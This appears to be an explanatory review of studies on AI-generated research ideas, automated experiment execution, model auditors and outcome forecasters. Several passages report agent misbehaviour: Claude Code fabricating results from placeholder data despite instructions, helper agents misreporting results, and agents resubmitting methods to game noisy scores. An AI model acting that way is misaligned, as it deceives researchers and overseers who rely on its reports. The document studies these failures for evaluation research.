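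Excluding this idea was reasonable for comparing methods, because the result would have reflected the executor's idea more than the original. But it also removed the clearest feasibility failure, so every remaining project was feasible by definition. Restoring the idea would hardly change the average quality scores. If it was a model's idea and had received a 1 overall, the model average would have fallen from 3.41 to 3.31. But restoring it would raise the number of feasibility failures from zero to one in 44.

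Another 22 people left for personal reasons. If a difficult idea contributed to even a few of these departures, the failure rate was higher than it looks. If people gave up on one kind of idea more often than the other, the remaining groups would no longer be fully comparable.

The 43 finished projects show that most of these ideas were feasible once a capable researcher fixed them. The original feasibility question allowed a PhD student one to two months, and 103 hours is less than three weeks of full-time work. But the executors replaced missing datasets and expensive evaluations. An automated system that followed the original plans literally would probably have failed more often.

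Thane, a commenter on an online forum, argues that these repairs helped the model ideas more than the human ones. Choosing a better dataset or comparison takes research judgment, which the human writers would have used in their own projects but the model might have lacked. On this view, the study overstates what the model could have achieved alone. This is plausible, but the study can't test it because nobody carried out their own idea.

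### Weak ideas, a narrow field and an old model

Thane also points out that both groups did badly in absolute terms. The human ideas averaged 4.0 overall in the final scores, which the form describes as "Ok but not good enough". Thane suspects that writers with an excellent idea would have kept it. An average also hides the best ideas, which matter most to a laboratory that can run only a few. By Thane's count, three of the 96 reviews of model ideas gave an overall score of 7, a clear acceptance. Each of those scores could come from a single generous reviewer, so they don't establish that any idea was that good.

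All the ideas were about prompting, and prompting methods can lose their value quickly as models improve. The human idea for mathematics, for example, was tested on a set of school problems where GPT-4 already got 98% right with an ordinary prompt. Breaking the problems into parts lowered this to 94%. An idea that looked useful when it was written may have had little room to improve results by the time someone tested it. This affects both human and model ideas, though perhaps not equally. Si and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to projects that involve training models or collecting large amounts of data, or to other sciences.

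Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the model ideas, is also more than two years old, and current models may make fewer of the mistakes that executors had to fix. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues found that model ideas fell within a narrow range, but that doesn't show how well such ideas would turn out. Finding out would require carrying out new ideas, each of which takes about 100 hours of skilled work. Because of that workload, the Stanford group later turned to automated execution.

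## When agents ran every proposal: the rTaste study

AI agents can build and run a small experiment in minutes, so they can test far more proposals than the 43 that people carried out. In October 2026, Kanke, of the University of Minnesota, had agents attempt 415 proposals. Proposing, building and rerunning the experiments cost about $1,600, or $4 each. The experiments were much smaller than the Stanford projects, but the agents attempted every proposal, so even those ranked last have outcomes.

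### What the agents committed to beforehand

Kanke chose seven papers on language processing that first appeared in August and September 2026, so that the agents would find little follow-up work to repeat. The study used six models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and Muse Spark 1.3 from Meta. Each model proposed five experiments per paper, once as a single agent and once as a team of four copies. In a team, two copies drafted experiments, a third criticised them, and a fourth chose and revised the final five. That makes 84 runs, one of which produced nothing because Anthropic's service refused the requests.

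Each proposal was a registration form that the agent could not change afterwards. It stated a hypothesis, the closest earlier work, the data and models, the method, and one statistic with a threshold. For quote-first answering, for example, the statistic could be the drop in the share of wrong answers, with a threshold of five percentage points. The form had to be complete because the agent that built the experiment saw only the form, the source paper and the paper's code.

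After its five registrations were final, the agent estimated each one's probability of meeting its threshold and ranked them from most to least worth pursuing. Kanke also asked a fresh copy of each of the six models for the same forecasts and rankings. These outside judges received the paper and the registrations, but not the code, the agent's reasoning or the name of the model that wrote the proposals.

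### Forty-five minutes on one GPU

Two models served as executors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. One of them built each experiment, and if it refused or exceeded its limits, the other made one attempt. The agents knew the limits when they wrote their proposals:

| Resource | Limit for each attempt |
|---|---|
| GPU machine | One A100, for 45 minutes |
| Building the experiment | 90 minutes in all |
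| Executor's own model calls | 60 calls, costing up to $6 |
| Models to experiment on | Open models with up to 8 billion parameters |
| Rerun on a new machine | 35 minutes |
| Commercial models and human annotators | Not allowed |

An executor had to keep the registered hypothesis, method and threshold. If a step was impossible as written, the executor could make the smallest change that left the question the same, and had to report the change.

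After the executor submitted its work, Kanke's system deleted the results, copied the code to a new machine and ran the evaluation again. Only the number from this rerun counted, so an executor could not get credit for a figure left over from an earlier run or typed in by hand. Of the 407 experiments with a value from both runs, 335 had identical values and 403 had the same verdict on the threshold. But the rerun uses the same code, so it can't detect mistakes in that code.

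### Three models audit the results

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 checked the code as auditors. Grok 4.7 was from outside the group of six. The auditors read the registration, the executor's notes, the rerun's output and the files it left. Each auditor judged whether the experiment followed its registration and whether its evidence was valid, then rated the experiment's research value from 0 to 3.

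Kanke calls an experiment sound if most auditors found it both faithful and valid. "Sound" here describes the finished run, whereas the conference reviewers in SoundnessBench and the experts who reread the plans judged the design. A faithful run of a badly designed experiment can count as sound in Kanke's sense, though it should get a low mark for value.

To test the auditors, Kanke had another model insert one defect into a copy of each of ten finished experiments. The copies still had to run and produce a number. The auditors flagged eight of the ten copies and none of the originals. With ten copies, the true detection rate could be from about 44% to 97%, and accidental mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones.

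The auditors agreed moderately on validity (kappa of 0.44 to 0.66, depending on the pair) and research value (0.56 to 0.69), but less on faithfulness (0.09 to 0.32). The figures for validity and research value exceed the 0.36 for confident human raters in TASTE, but the auditors were judging completed results, which is easier than judging a plan. Models may also make the same mistakes, which would raise their agreement without making them more accurate.

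### From 415 proposals to 73

| Stage | Proposals | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 415 | 100% |
| Delivered at the first attempt | 397 | 96% |
| Delivered in the end | 412 | 99% |
| Delivered and sound | 369 | 89% |
| Sound, valuable and new | 194 | 47% |
| Also non-obvious and beyond the source paper | 73 | 18% |

Almost every proposal was feasible. AlphaIdeaBench's judge also gave most proposals high marks for feasibility, but nobody ran those plans. Kanke's figures show that current models can fit a small experiment into a budget they know in advance. The median experiment took only 12 minutes to build, so the figures don't show that models can do the same for larger projects.

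Delivery is also an easy standard to meet. All ten sabotaged copies were designed to meet it, and 69 of Muse Spark's 70 proposals met it, but only eight of Muse Spark's proposals were sound, valuable and new. The counts below follow from the published averages and totals.

| Proposing model | Proposals | Delivered | Sound, valuable and new | Non-obvious and beyond the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
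| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70 | 69 | 47 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 65 | 42 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70 | 69 | 41 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 70 | 37 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 70 | 70 | 19 | 13 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 70 | 69 | 8 | 12 |
| All | 415 | 412 | 194 | 126 |

The last column includes experiments that were unsound, of little value or not new, which is why its total is 126 and not 73.

"Valuable" means a median research value of 2 or 3. "New" means that neither of two model judges with a literature search found close earlier work. Claude Opus 5.5 found close work for 28 proposals, and GPT-6.1 Sol found it for 117. If Kanke had relied on Opus alone, more than 194 proposals might have passed.

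Calling a proposal new also mostly meant that nobody had published the idea yet, because the source papers were only weeks old. To find out which proposals were obvious, Kanke gave each of the six models only the source paper and asked it to list ten follow-ups. 44% of the proposals matched something on a list. One source paper described a faster way to generate text and argued in its appendix that the method is correct. In all eight runs by the four larger models, the first experiment the agent wrote was the same check of that argument.

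The figure of 73 comes from a separate review by the three models that did the auditing. For each experiment, they estimated how many of ten researchers who had just read the paper would think of it. An experiment counted as non-obvious if at least two of the models estimated two or fewer and the paper neither reported nor suggested it. To count as "beyond the paper", it had to build on the paper or open a new direction, not just check or explain its results.

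Sol and Astra wrote two thirds of these less obvious experiments. But the reviewers recommended a larger study more often after the experiments from Opus and Fable, which stayed closer to the papers. A laboratory's choice of model might therefore depend on whether it wants a published claim checked or a new research direction.

Out of five experiments, teams produced 0.71 more that were sound, valuable and new than single researchers did, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.10 to 1.52. The teams also cost 56% more.

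### Why a missed threshold can be good evidence

Of the 369 sound experiments, 135 met their thresholds and 234 missed them. A fifth of those that met their thresholds gave inconclusive evidence, and half of those that missed gave informative evidence, so roughly 108 informative experiments met their thresholds and 117 missed. A laboratory that kept only the experiments that met their thresholds would discard more than half of its informative results.

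Some of the informative misses supported the hypothesis but fell short of an ambitious threshold. In four runs based on one paper, agents tested the hypothesis that a text-generating model's own errors do more damage than random errors of the same size. All three reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three of the experiments met the threshold their agents had set, a difference of five percentage points, but the fourth missed its agent's threshold of eight.

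A threshold is also harder to meet when it applies to a bound of the confidence interval instead of the measured effect. If quote-first answering cuts wrong answers by 6.5 points, with a 95% interval from 4.1 to 8.9, the measured fall passes a five-point threshold but the lower end of the interval doesn't. Astra and Sol used an interval's bound in 122 of their 140 proposals, while the other models rarely did. Sound experiments with this stricter test met their thresholds 22% of the time, compared with 45% for those with a plain threshold. Pass rates therefore can't show which model has the better hypotheses.

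### How accurate the forecasts were

Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the experiment meets its threshold and 0 if it misses:

Forecast 80%, threshold met: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

Forecast 80%, threshold missed: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A forecaster who made both of these forecasts would score the average of the two scores, 0.34. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

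The proposing agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a base-rate forecast that gave every proposal the pass rate observed for the other six papers. So the agents could partly predict which of their experiments would meet their thresholds, but their error was only a fifth lower than the base-rate forecast's.

The agents' inside knowledge didn't measurably help them forecast their results. Single researchers could read the code and search the literature, and team leads had drafts from agents that could. Yet on average the agents beat fresh copies of their own models by only 0.006 (95% interval −0.009 to 0.021). One reason may be that each registration had to include everything the executor needed, which left the agent with little private information. This is encouraging for anyone rating proposals, because a reader of a detailed plan may be able to forecast its result about as well as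 its author can.

Averaging the six outside judges' probabilities gave 0.179, the best result Kanke reports. Astra did equally well alone, while the weakest judge, Luna, scored 0.216. Averaging matched the best judge without anyone having to know which judge that was. However, the average's lead over the proposing agents is small for a study of seven papers and may not hold for other papers.

These forecasts are the part of the study that depends least on opinion, since the number from the rerun decides whether an experiment met its threshold. But Brier scores for different sets of proposals are hard to compare. If a share p of experiments pass and a forecaster always answers p, the expected score is:

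p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p × (1 − p)

When half of the experiments pass, this constant forecast scores 0.25, and when a fifth pass, it scores 0.16. Rare events are easier to forecast by this measure. The last column below gives this score for each model's pass rate.

| Proposals from | Share that met the threshold | Brier score of the agent's forecasts | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
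| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.160 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.169 | 0.210 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.236 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.248 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.251 | 0.206 |

Astra's low score partly reflects its strict thresholds. Luna would have done better by giving every proposal a 29% chance, although that rate was not available beforehand.

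### The first choice and the first one written

The auditors ranked each set of five finished experiments by research value. The agent's first choice was the one they ranked highest 38% of the time, compared with 20% expected from a random pick. For a laboratory with money for only one experiment, a good first choice matters more than accurate probabilities for all five.

The experiment the agent wrote first did about as well as the one it ranked first. The top-ranked experiment beat it by three percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8 to 15, so the study doesn't show that ranking works better than taking the first experiment written. The two were the same experiment in 47% of runs. The top-ranked experiment was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

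The first experiment an agent wrote was on a list of obvious follow-ups in 61% of runs, compared with 35% for the fifth. Agents' first choices also met their thresholds more often than their last choices (47% against 29%). The auditors also preferred obvious follow-ups and experiments that met their thresholds, which Kanke attributes mainly to the clearer evidence from those experiments. Some of the 38% may therefore come from a preference for safe experiments that agents and auditors share.

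The agents also knew that all five proposals would run, so a careless ranking had no consequences. They might rank more carefully if the ranking determined how a budget was spent.

### No human raters

Language models made every judgment of soundness, value, novelty and obviousness, so nobody knows how many of the 194 experiments a human expert would call valuable. Ho and colleagues found that model judges are lenient, which is a reason to suspect that 194 is too high. Experts could give a rough answer by grading a random sample of 50, for much less than the Stanford study cost.

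The auditors had also seen the outcomes. Reviewers of the Stanford projects seemed to give projects with disappointing results lower marks on everything, and a model might do the same. Kanke told the auditors that a well-supported negative finding could earn a high mark, but they may not have followed that instruction. Having a second set of judges score the plan and code without seeing the results would help separate the quality of the experiment from its result.

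Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed, ran, audited and reviewed experiments, and also judged their novelty. They cast two of the three votes in each audit, a majority. In 58 of the 412 delivered experiments, a separate copy of the proposing model had also written the code. The auditors were not told which model had done what, but they could still favour work that resembled their own. Agents' rankings agreed more with judges from the same company than with other judges. However, Astra and Sol wrote the most experiments that were non-obvious and went beyond the paper in each reviewer's separate judgement, including Grok's, so favouritism is unlikely to explain that result.

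### When the executor fails

An experiment can fail because of the proposal or because of the agent that carries it out. The first executor failed to complete 18 proposals, and the second completed 15 of them. With only the first executor, Kanke would have recorded all 18 as infeasible, although at most three were impossible within the limits.

Soundness depended on the executor too. The auditors judged 18% of the experiments that Opus built unsound, compared with 3% of those that Sol built. If each built about half of the 412 experiments, Opus built about 37 of the 43 unsound ones. The assignment wasn't random, since each executor received all five proposals from a run. But executors alternated between papers, so differences in the proposals probably don't explain the whole gap. Despite the gap in soundness, the two executors' experiments produced informative evidence equally often.

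A failure is harder to deal with when the executor hides it. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carry out ten model-written proposals. For eight of them, it reported results from synthetic or placeholder data, often after a program crashed or a software package was missing. It did this even when the instructions forbade fabrication. One human reviewer became suspicious because the paper reported a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should have scored about 0.5.

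In the same study, model judges gave Claude's proposals an average of 7.8 out of 10 for soundness and its finished papers 4.1, though the two averages cover different numbers of tasks. This gap is not good evidence that the proposals were badly overrated, because invented results don't test a proposal. If nobody notices that the results were invented, they can also make a poor proposal look successful. Chen and colleagues found more invented results when the judge could inspect the code and logs than when people read only the paper. The agent dates from early 2025, so the eight-in-ten figure is no guide to current models.

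More recent agents can do the engineering honestly and still test a hypothesis poorly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. It had six days, $3,000 of model credit and GPU time for each question. The agents debugged their machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the agents' papers as clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

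The graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents dropped them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. One agent was trying to detect when new data differ from the data a model was trained on. It rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then argued that no such detector could exist. One grader called this inference "a huge leap".

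A record of these runs would list several hypotheses as tested and failed, even though the agents had barely tested them. Better experiments might have refuted them too, so the study doesn't show that the hypotheses were right. The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. Kirgis and colleagues also found five cases in which a helper agent misreported a result, and the main agent caught all five.

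Kanke's executors could not abandon a hypothesis in this way, because the registration fixed the test in advance. This makes the proposer, not the executor, responsible for a weak test, as a study of proposals requires. However, it also prevents executors from improving a plan when the first results show how.

### How much agents can complete in late 2026

For larger jobs than Kanke's, the latest figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18. They are estimates of how often agents completed tasks for the company's researchers without human help, as summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

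| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over to agents. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed between March and October. Researchers interviewed for the report still criticised the agents' research judgment.

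Kanke's 99% and OpenAI's 46% are compatible because Kanke's experiments were small, were designed to fit the executor's limits, and only had to produce a number to count as delivered. A proposal on the scale of the Stanford projects would contain many tasks that each take several hours. Even if it had only three tasks of two to four hours, an agent with an independent 46% chance of completing each would complete all three about 10% of the time. Retries and human help would raise that figure.

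Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI estimates a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. A proposal to make models answer faster may require such code, so an automated executor could fail at it much more often than at a proposal to compare two prompts, even if both ideas are equally good.

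## Running ideas in bulk and predicting which will work

Once researchers can run hundreds of experiments, they can use the results to improve the ideas. They can show a model which of its earlier ideas worked, reward it for ideas that work, or train another model to predict results so that a laboratory tests only the promising ideas. These methods all require an outcome that a computer can measure, such as accuracy on a set of problems. Such measures are common in machine learning, the field of all the studies below.

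### An executor that returns a score

The Stanford group that had paid 43 researchers to carry out ideas used software instead in its next study. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an automated executor and asked language models to improve two training programs.

One program does pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text. It trains a small model for 25 minutes on eight GPUs. The score depends on the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The other program does post-training, in which an existing model is trained further in a particular skill. It trains a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics for a fixed time, and the score is the model's accuracy on problems kept out of the training.

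Each idea was a few sentences long, with a brief description of the code changes. One of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas was to adjust the mix of easy and hard problems to how well the model was doing. Another was to give more weight in training to the words that contributed most to a correct answer. Both sound sensible, but the first reached 64.0% accuracy and the second 45.2%, compared with 48.0% for the unmodified program. The first idea also reused settings that worked in earlier rounds, so not all of its lead comes from the idea itself.

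To carry out an idea, a coding model is given the idea and the training program, and writes ten alternative sets of changes. If a set can't be applied to the program, the model gets the error message and revises the set, up to twice. The automated executor keeps the first set that can be applied, finds free GPUs, runs the training and returns the score. If the program crashes during the run, nobody repairs it. The human executors, by contrast, had about 100 hours per idea and could replace a missing dataset.

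Even so, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded 50 of its own ideas for each problem, 90% of the pre-training ideas and 84% of the post-training ideas ran and produced a score. When GPT-5 coded the same ideas, 78% and 42% did. At least 21 of the 50 post-training ideas therefore ran when Claude coded them but failed when GPT-5 coded them, so those failures reflect GPT-5's coding more than the ideas' feasibility.

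### What the search gained

Si and colleagues then used the scores to guide an evolutionary search, which changes the model's input but not the model itself. In the first round, a model proposed 50 post-training ideas or 80 pre-training ideas. In the next round, half of its ideas were variants of ones that had beaten the baseline, and the other half had to differ from earlier ones. The share of variants gradually increased in later rounds. The table shows the best result after ten rounds.

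| | Post-training accuracy | Time for pre-training to reach a set loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified program | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best idea from the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human results come from a Stanford course, where students had the same post-training assignment, and from a public pre-training contest. The search matched the best student but was far behind the contest's leaders. The search's 69.4% is the highest of 500 scores on the same problems, so luck probably contributed a little, though not enough to explain a gain of 21 points.

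These gains came from a few exceptional ideas. The post-training ideas that changed the algorithm scored between 44.5% and 46.5% on average, depending on the model, which is below the unmodified program's score. The winning idea was modest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found early on that a simpler version of the standard training method worked better in this setup, then tuned the settings.

Three rounds of search with feedback, using GPT-5, found better pre-training ideas than sampling the same number of ideas without feedback. But the ideas from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon stopped improving, and only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ones in later rounds. Si and colleagues did not test whether the winning ideas also work on larger models or other data.

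### Why rewarding success narrowed the ideas

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, making it more likely to produce outputs like those that earned high rewards. Si and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-30B, an open model. For ideas about pre-training, the reward was 1 divided by the validation loss, or 0 if the idea failed to run.

The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds, but the best idea in each round showed no clear improvement. The unmodified program has a loss of 3.255, which would earn a reward of 0.307. If every idea that ran had earned that same reward, the rise in the average would mean the share of ideas that ran had grown from 63% to 80%. Actual scores varied more, but the average could have risen this much without any idea beating the unmodified program.

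The same arithmetic shows why the reward favours caution. The best loss in the whole search, 3.141, would earn 0.318, only 0.011 more than matching the baseline. Suppose that a trivial change always runs and matches the baseline. An ambitious idea that would equal the search's best result then has to run at least 96.5% of the time to earn as much on average:

0.307 / 0.318 ≈ 0.965

Even the 90% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed with its own pre-training ideas would not be enough.

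Qwen's ideas did become more cautious. At the start, 51 of the 128 ideas in a round were one of two simple changes, either swapping one standard way of rescaling the network's internal values for another or averaging the network's weights over the course of training. By the end, 119 were. Qwen's reasoning also became shorter, probably because ideas that followed long reasoning tended to be more complicated and ran less often. The lay summary of *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) describes the result as convergence on "safe, simple ideas".

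This is a bad tradeoff for a laboratory, which needs one idea that beats its current method. Having 119 versions of two known tricks is little more useful than having two. Si and colleagues tried showing the model earlier results, rewarding longer answers and penalising similar ideas, but they stopped those runs early because none of these changes clearly helped in the first rounds.

Rewarding only improvement over the baseline would remove the advantage of trivial changes, because an idea that matched the baseline would get no more reward than one that crashed. But if few early ideas beat the baseline, the model would have little to learn from.

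### Agents' methods and ideas from 28 researchers

Automated execution also lets researchers compare human and model ideas by their measured results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) made this comparison at Anthropic for ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, saw the scores and tried again. The agents could also read one another's results.

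For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A rise from 40% to 70% closes half the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so it is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method also scores zero if it clearly damages the model's general abilities.

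The human ideas came from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the problems. They submitted 30 ideas on seven of the ten problems and had up to eight hours for each. They could use AI to find papers and write up the idea, but the concept had to be their own. Chen and colleagues implemented each accepted idea as faithfully as they could, trained the model three times with different random seeds, and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

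The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. No human idea scored above zero on three of the seven while preserving the model's general abilities.

The comparison was uneven, and Chen and colleagues do not present it as a direct contest. The researchers never saw any results, so they could not fix an idea that failed on a single benchmark. One of them described the training settings in a proposal as "starting values to tune", but had no chance to tune them. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 methods per problem, compared with about four human ideas.

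The agents could have won all seven comparisons just because they tried more methods. If their methods and the human ideas were equally good on average and varied in the same way, the best of 150 agent methods would beat the best of four human ideas about 97% of the time, and the agents would win all seven comparisons about four times in five. The agents' methods often resembled one another, so they were worth fewer than 150 independent attempts, but the advantage was still large. The result is good evidence that an inexpensive search can beat a few untested expert ideas, but weak evidence that a typical agent's idea is better than a typical researcher's. A fairer test would compare the human ideas with the first method each agent proposed, before it had seen any scores.

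Five agents cost about $130 in model fees over 6.4 hours, not counting GPUs, while a researcher who used all eight hours earned $1,200.

Choosing the best of many noisy scores also gives agents a reason to resubmit the same method, since it may score higher by chance. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, and 26 of those cases were resubmissions of this kind.

### How quickly the agents converged

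For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centered on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as when asked plainly. The agent added pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, so the model could not simply learn to contradict everything.

Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. But all the agents read the same survey of published research, so even those that chose their own direction had human ideas to draw on. The comparison shows only that the agents did not need a person to choose the starting point.

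Starting from different human ideas did not keep the agents' methods diverse for long. On the jailbreak problem, Chen and colleagues sorted methods into eight families and measured how evenly the agents used them, with 3 bits meaning perfectly even use. Teams given five different human ideas started at 1.9 bits, and teams given one shared idea started at 1.5 bits. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs every kind of team was near 0.4 bits, which is about as varied as drawing 92% of methods from one family and 8% from another. Nobody was training the agents to propose safer ideas, so reinforcement learning isn't the only cause of narrowing, and copying whichever method leads the scoreboard has a similar effect.

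Researchers can limit narrowing, at least on a small scale. In two further runs, a model judge rejected any method it did not rate as surprising enough. The winning methods were rated much more novel than the earlier winners and scored as well or better on the benchmarks. But in separate tests with new conversations, the more novel method did much better on one problem and worse on the other.

These experiments took about half an hour each. Far fewer attempts would be possible on problems that appear only after days of work, and Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict which methods are worth running.

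### Choosing the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) had already built such a forecaster in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of methods compared in the same paper on at least three benchmarks, and counted the method that won on more benchmarks as the better one. Using pairs from one paper avoids comparing results from teams with different data or settings. A model summarised each method without its results, and student annotators checked the test pairs.

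The forecaster was a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 pairs of ideas, with a search tool that read earlier papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, it chose correctly 77% of the time, compared with about 51% for GPT-4.1 without the training. As in *Tampered ML*, an answer counted only if the model chose correctly with the two ideas shown in either order. Guessing separately for each order would score 25%, while picking one idea at random and keeping it for both orders would score 50%.

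Searching for papers helped only when the model received summaries of the full text. In a test of GPT-4.1 without the special training, abstracts lowered accuracy from 42% to 39% and made the model favour older ideas, while summaries of full papers raised accuracy to 53%. A baseline method's abstract seldom explains when the method fails.

Wen and colleagues then gave 45 pairs on language processing to 25 researchers, five for each of five topics. The majority vote of the five was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance, and the model was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best expert on each topic raised the experts' accuracy to 60%, but this overstates their ability because Wen and colleagues picked the best ones using the same 45 pairs. A difference of seven pairs out of 45 could be due to chance, so the model's lead over the experts is less certain than its 77% on the full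 test.

Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time. Five people voting by coin toss would agree with their majority 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards it. The experts spent nine minutes on each pair and were often misled by mathematically complex ideas that did not work.

The model may have learned shortcuts of its own. Papers usually report that their new method wins, so a model could score well by recognising which idea is newer. Its accuracy was similar whether the newer or the older method had won, which is evidence against this. Wen and colleagues also tested 289 possible shortcuts suggested by a language model, such as favouring ideas designed for one task. Accuracy averaged 81% when a shortcut favoured the right answer and 69% when it favoured the wrong one, so the model relied partly on such features.

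A harder test used 33 then-unpublished results from the Stanford projects, which human researchers had carried out. The model had to predict whether each new idea would beat its baseline, and it was right on 21 (63.6%). With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 78%. If most of the new ideas failed, always predicting that the baseline would win might be just as accurate.

### A smaller model and a wider test

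*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) is a follow-up that used a much smaller model. Its 11,488 pairs of ideas came from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score. After training on most of these pairs, a model with eight billion parameters chose the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. Again, an answer counted as correct only if the model chose the better idea whichever one was shown first.

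The ideas in the main test came from the same leaderboards and years as the training ideas, so the test was not quite a forecast. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, no version of the model reached 50%, and GPT-5 scored 46%. The model seems to have learned mostly about language-processing benchmarks.

Mule and colleagues also tested their models on pairs from Wen and colleagues, and the best version scored 67.5%. They compare this with the 51.4% that GPT-4.1 scored without training, but GPT-4.1 had scored 77% after training.

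Neither study found a model that both predicts accurately and gives reliable reasons. Training GPT-4.1 to explain itself before answering reduced its accuracy to about 48%. Mule and colleagues reached 71% with models that gave reasons, but one of these models often gave superficial ones, such as that an idea was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates. Without reliable reasons, a laboratory can use such a model to rank proposals but not to repair them.

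### Reading the code or running a pilot

A forecaster can also be built into a research agent to choose what the agent runs next. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta with an agent that improves machine-learning programs step by step. Normally the agent writes one change to its best program and runs it. With a preference model, it writes 15 alternative changes, uses the model to compare them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and runs only the winner.

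To develop the preference model, Foster and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of alternative changes from earlier runs. They valued each change by the best test score that the resulting program, or any later program built on it, had reached, and they dropped pairs that were nearly tied. Random guessing would pick the better change half the time.

| What the preference model does before choosing | Accuracy |
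|---|---|
| Reads plans, code and earlier scores (three single models) | 65–67% |
| Reads the same, with another model weighing all three models' arguments | 69.4% |
| Runs pilot experiments for up to 5 minutes | 78.5% |
| Runs pilot experiments for up to 30 minutes | 82.8% |
| Runs pilot experiments for up to 4 hours | 84.0% |

A pilot experiment is a small, quick version of the planned one. The models trained for less time, used part of the data or simplified the program. Pilot experiments with a five-minute limit reduced the error rate from about 33% to 21.5%. Extending the limit to four hours reduced it only to 16%.

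Pilots were less reliable when they left out something the candidate depended on. For example, choices were less accurate when the pilot dropped the learning-rate schedule, and more accurate when it used all the data.

A pilot of quote-first answering might use 100 questions instead of 2,000. Its margin of error would be seven or eight percentage points, too wide to confirm the predicted five-point fall in wrong answers. But the pilot would quickly show whether the program crashes or the quoting step makes the model decline half the questions.

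The way Foster and colleagues valued candidates may have made pilots look more predictive than they are. The original agent built mostly on programs with good early scores, which gave those programs more chances to reach a high score later. A pilot measures something close to the early score, so it may partly predict which candidates the agent would build on.

### What better choices gained the agent

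Foster and colleagues then ran the full agent on 20 tasks, ten times each, with 24 hours on one GPU per run. On their scale, 0 is the worst result any agent had produced and 1 is the best published result. The agent averaged 0.684 without a preference model, 0.711 with one that only read, and 0.729 with one that also ran five-minute pilots. The pilots used up part of the 24 hours, so the agent that ran them improved slowly at first and overtook the others later.

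Perfect choices would not have added much more. An agent that ran all 15 candidates and kept the one with the best validation score, with only the winner's time counted, averaged 0.748. Choosing by reading alone achieved about 40% of that possible improvement, and choosing with pilots achieved about 70%. Both preference models reached the unaided agent's final score after about 15 hours.

A run with either preference model beat a run without one about 59% of the time. This advantage is barely statistically significant, as the 95% intervals start just above 50%. The evidence that pilots work better than reading alone in the full agent is even weaker.

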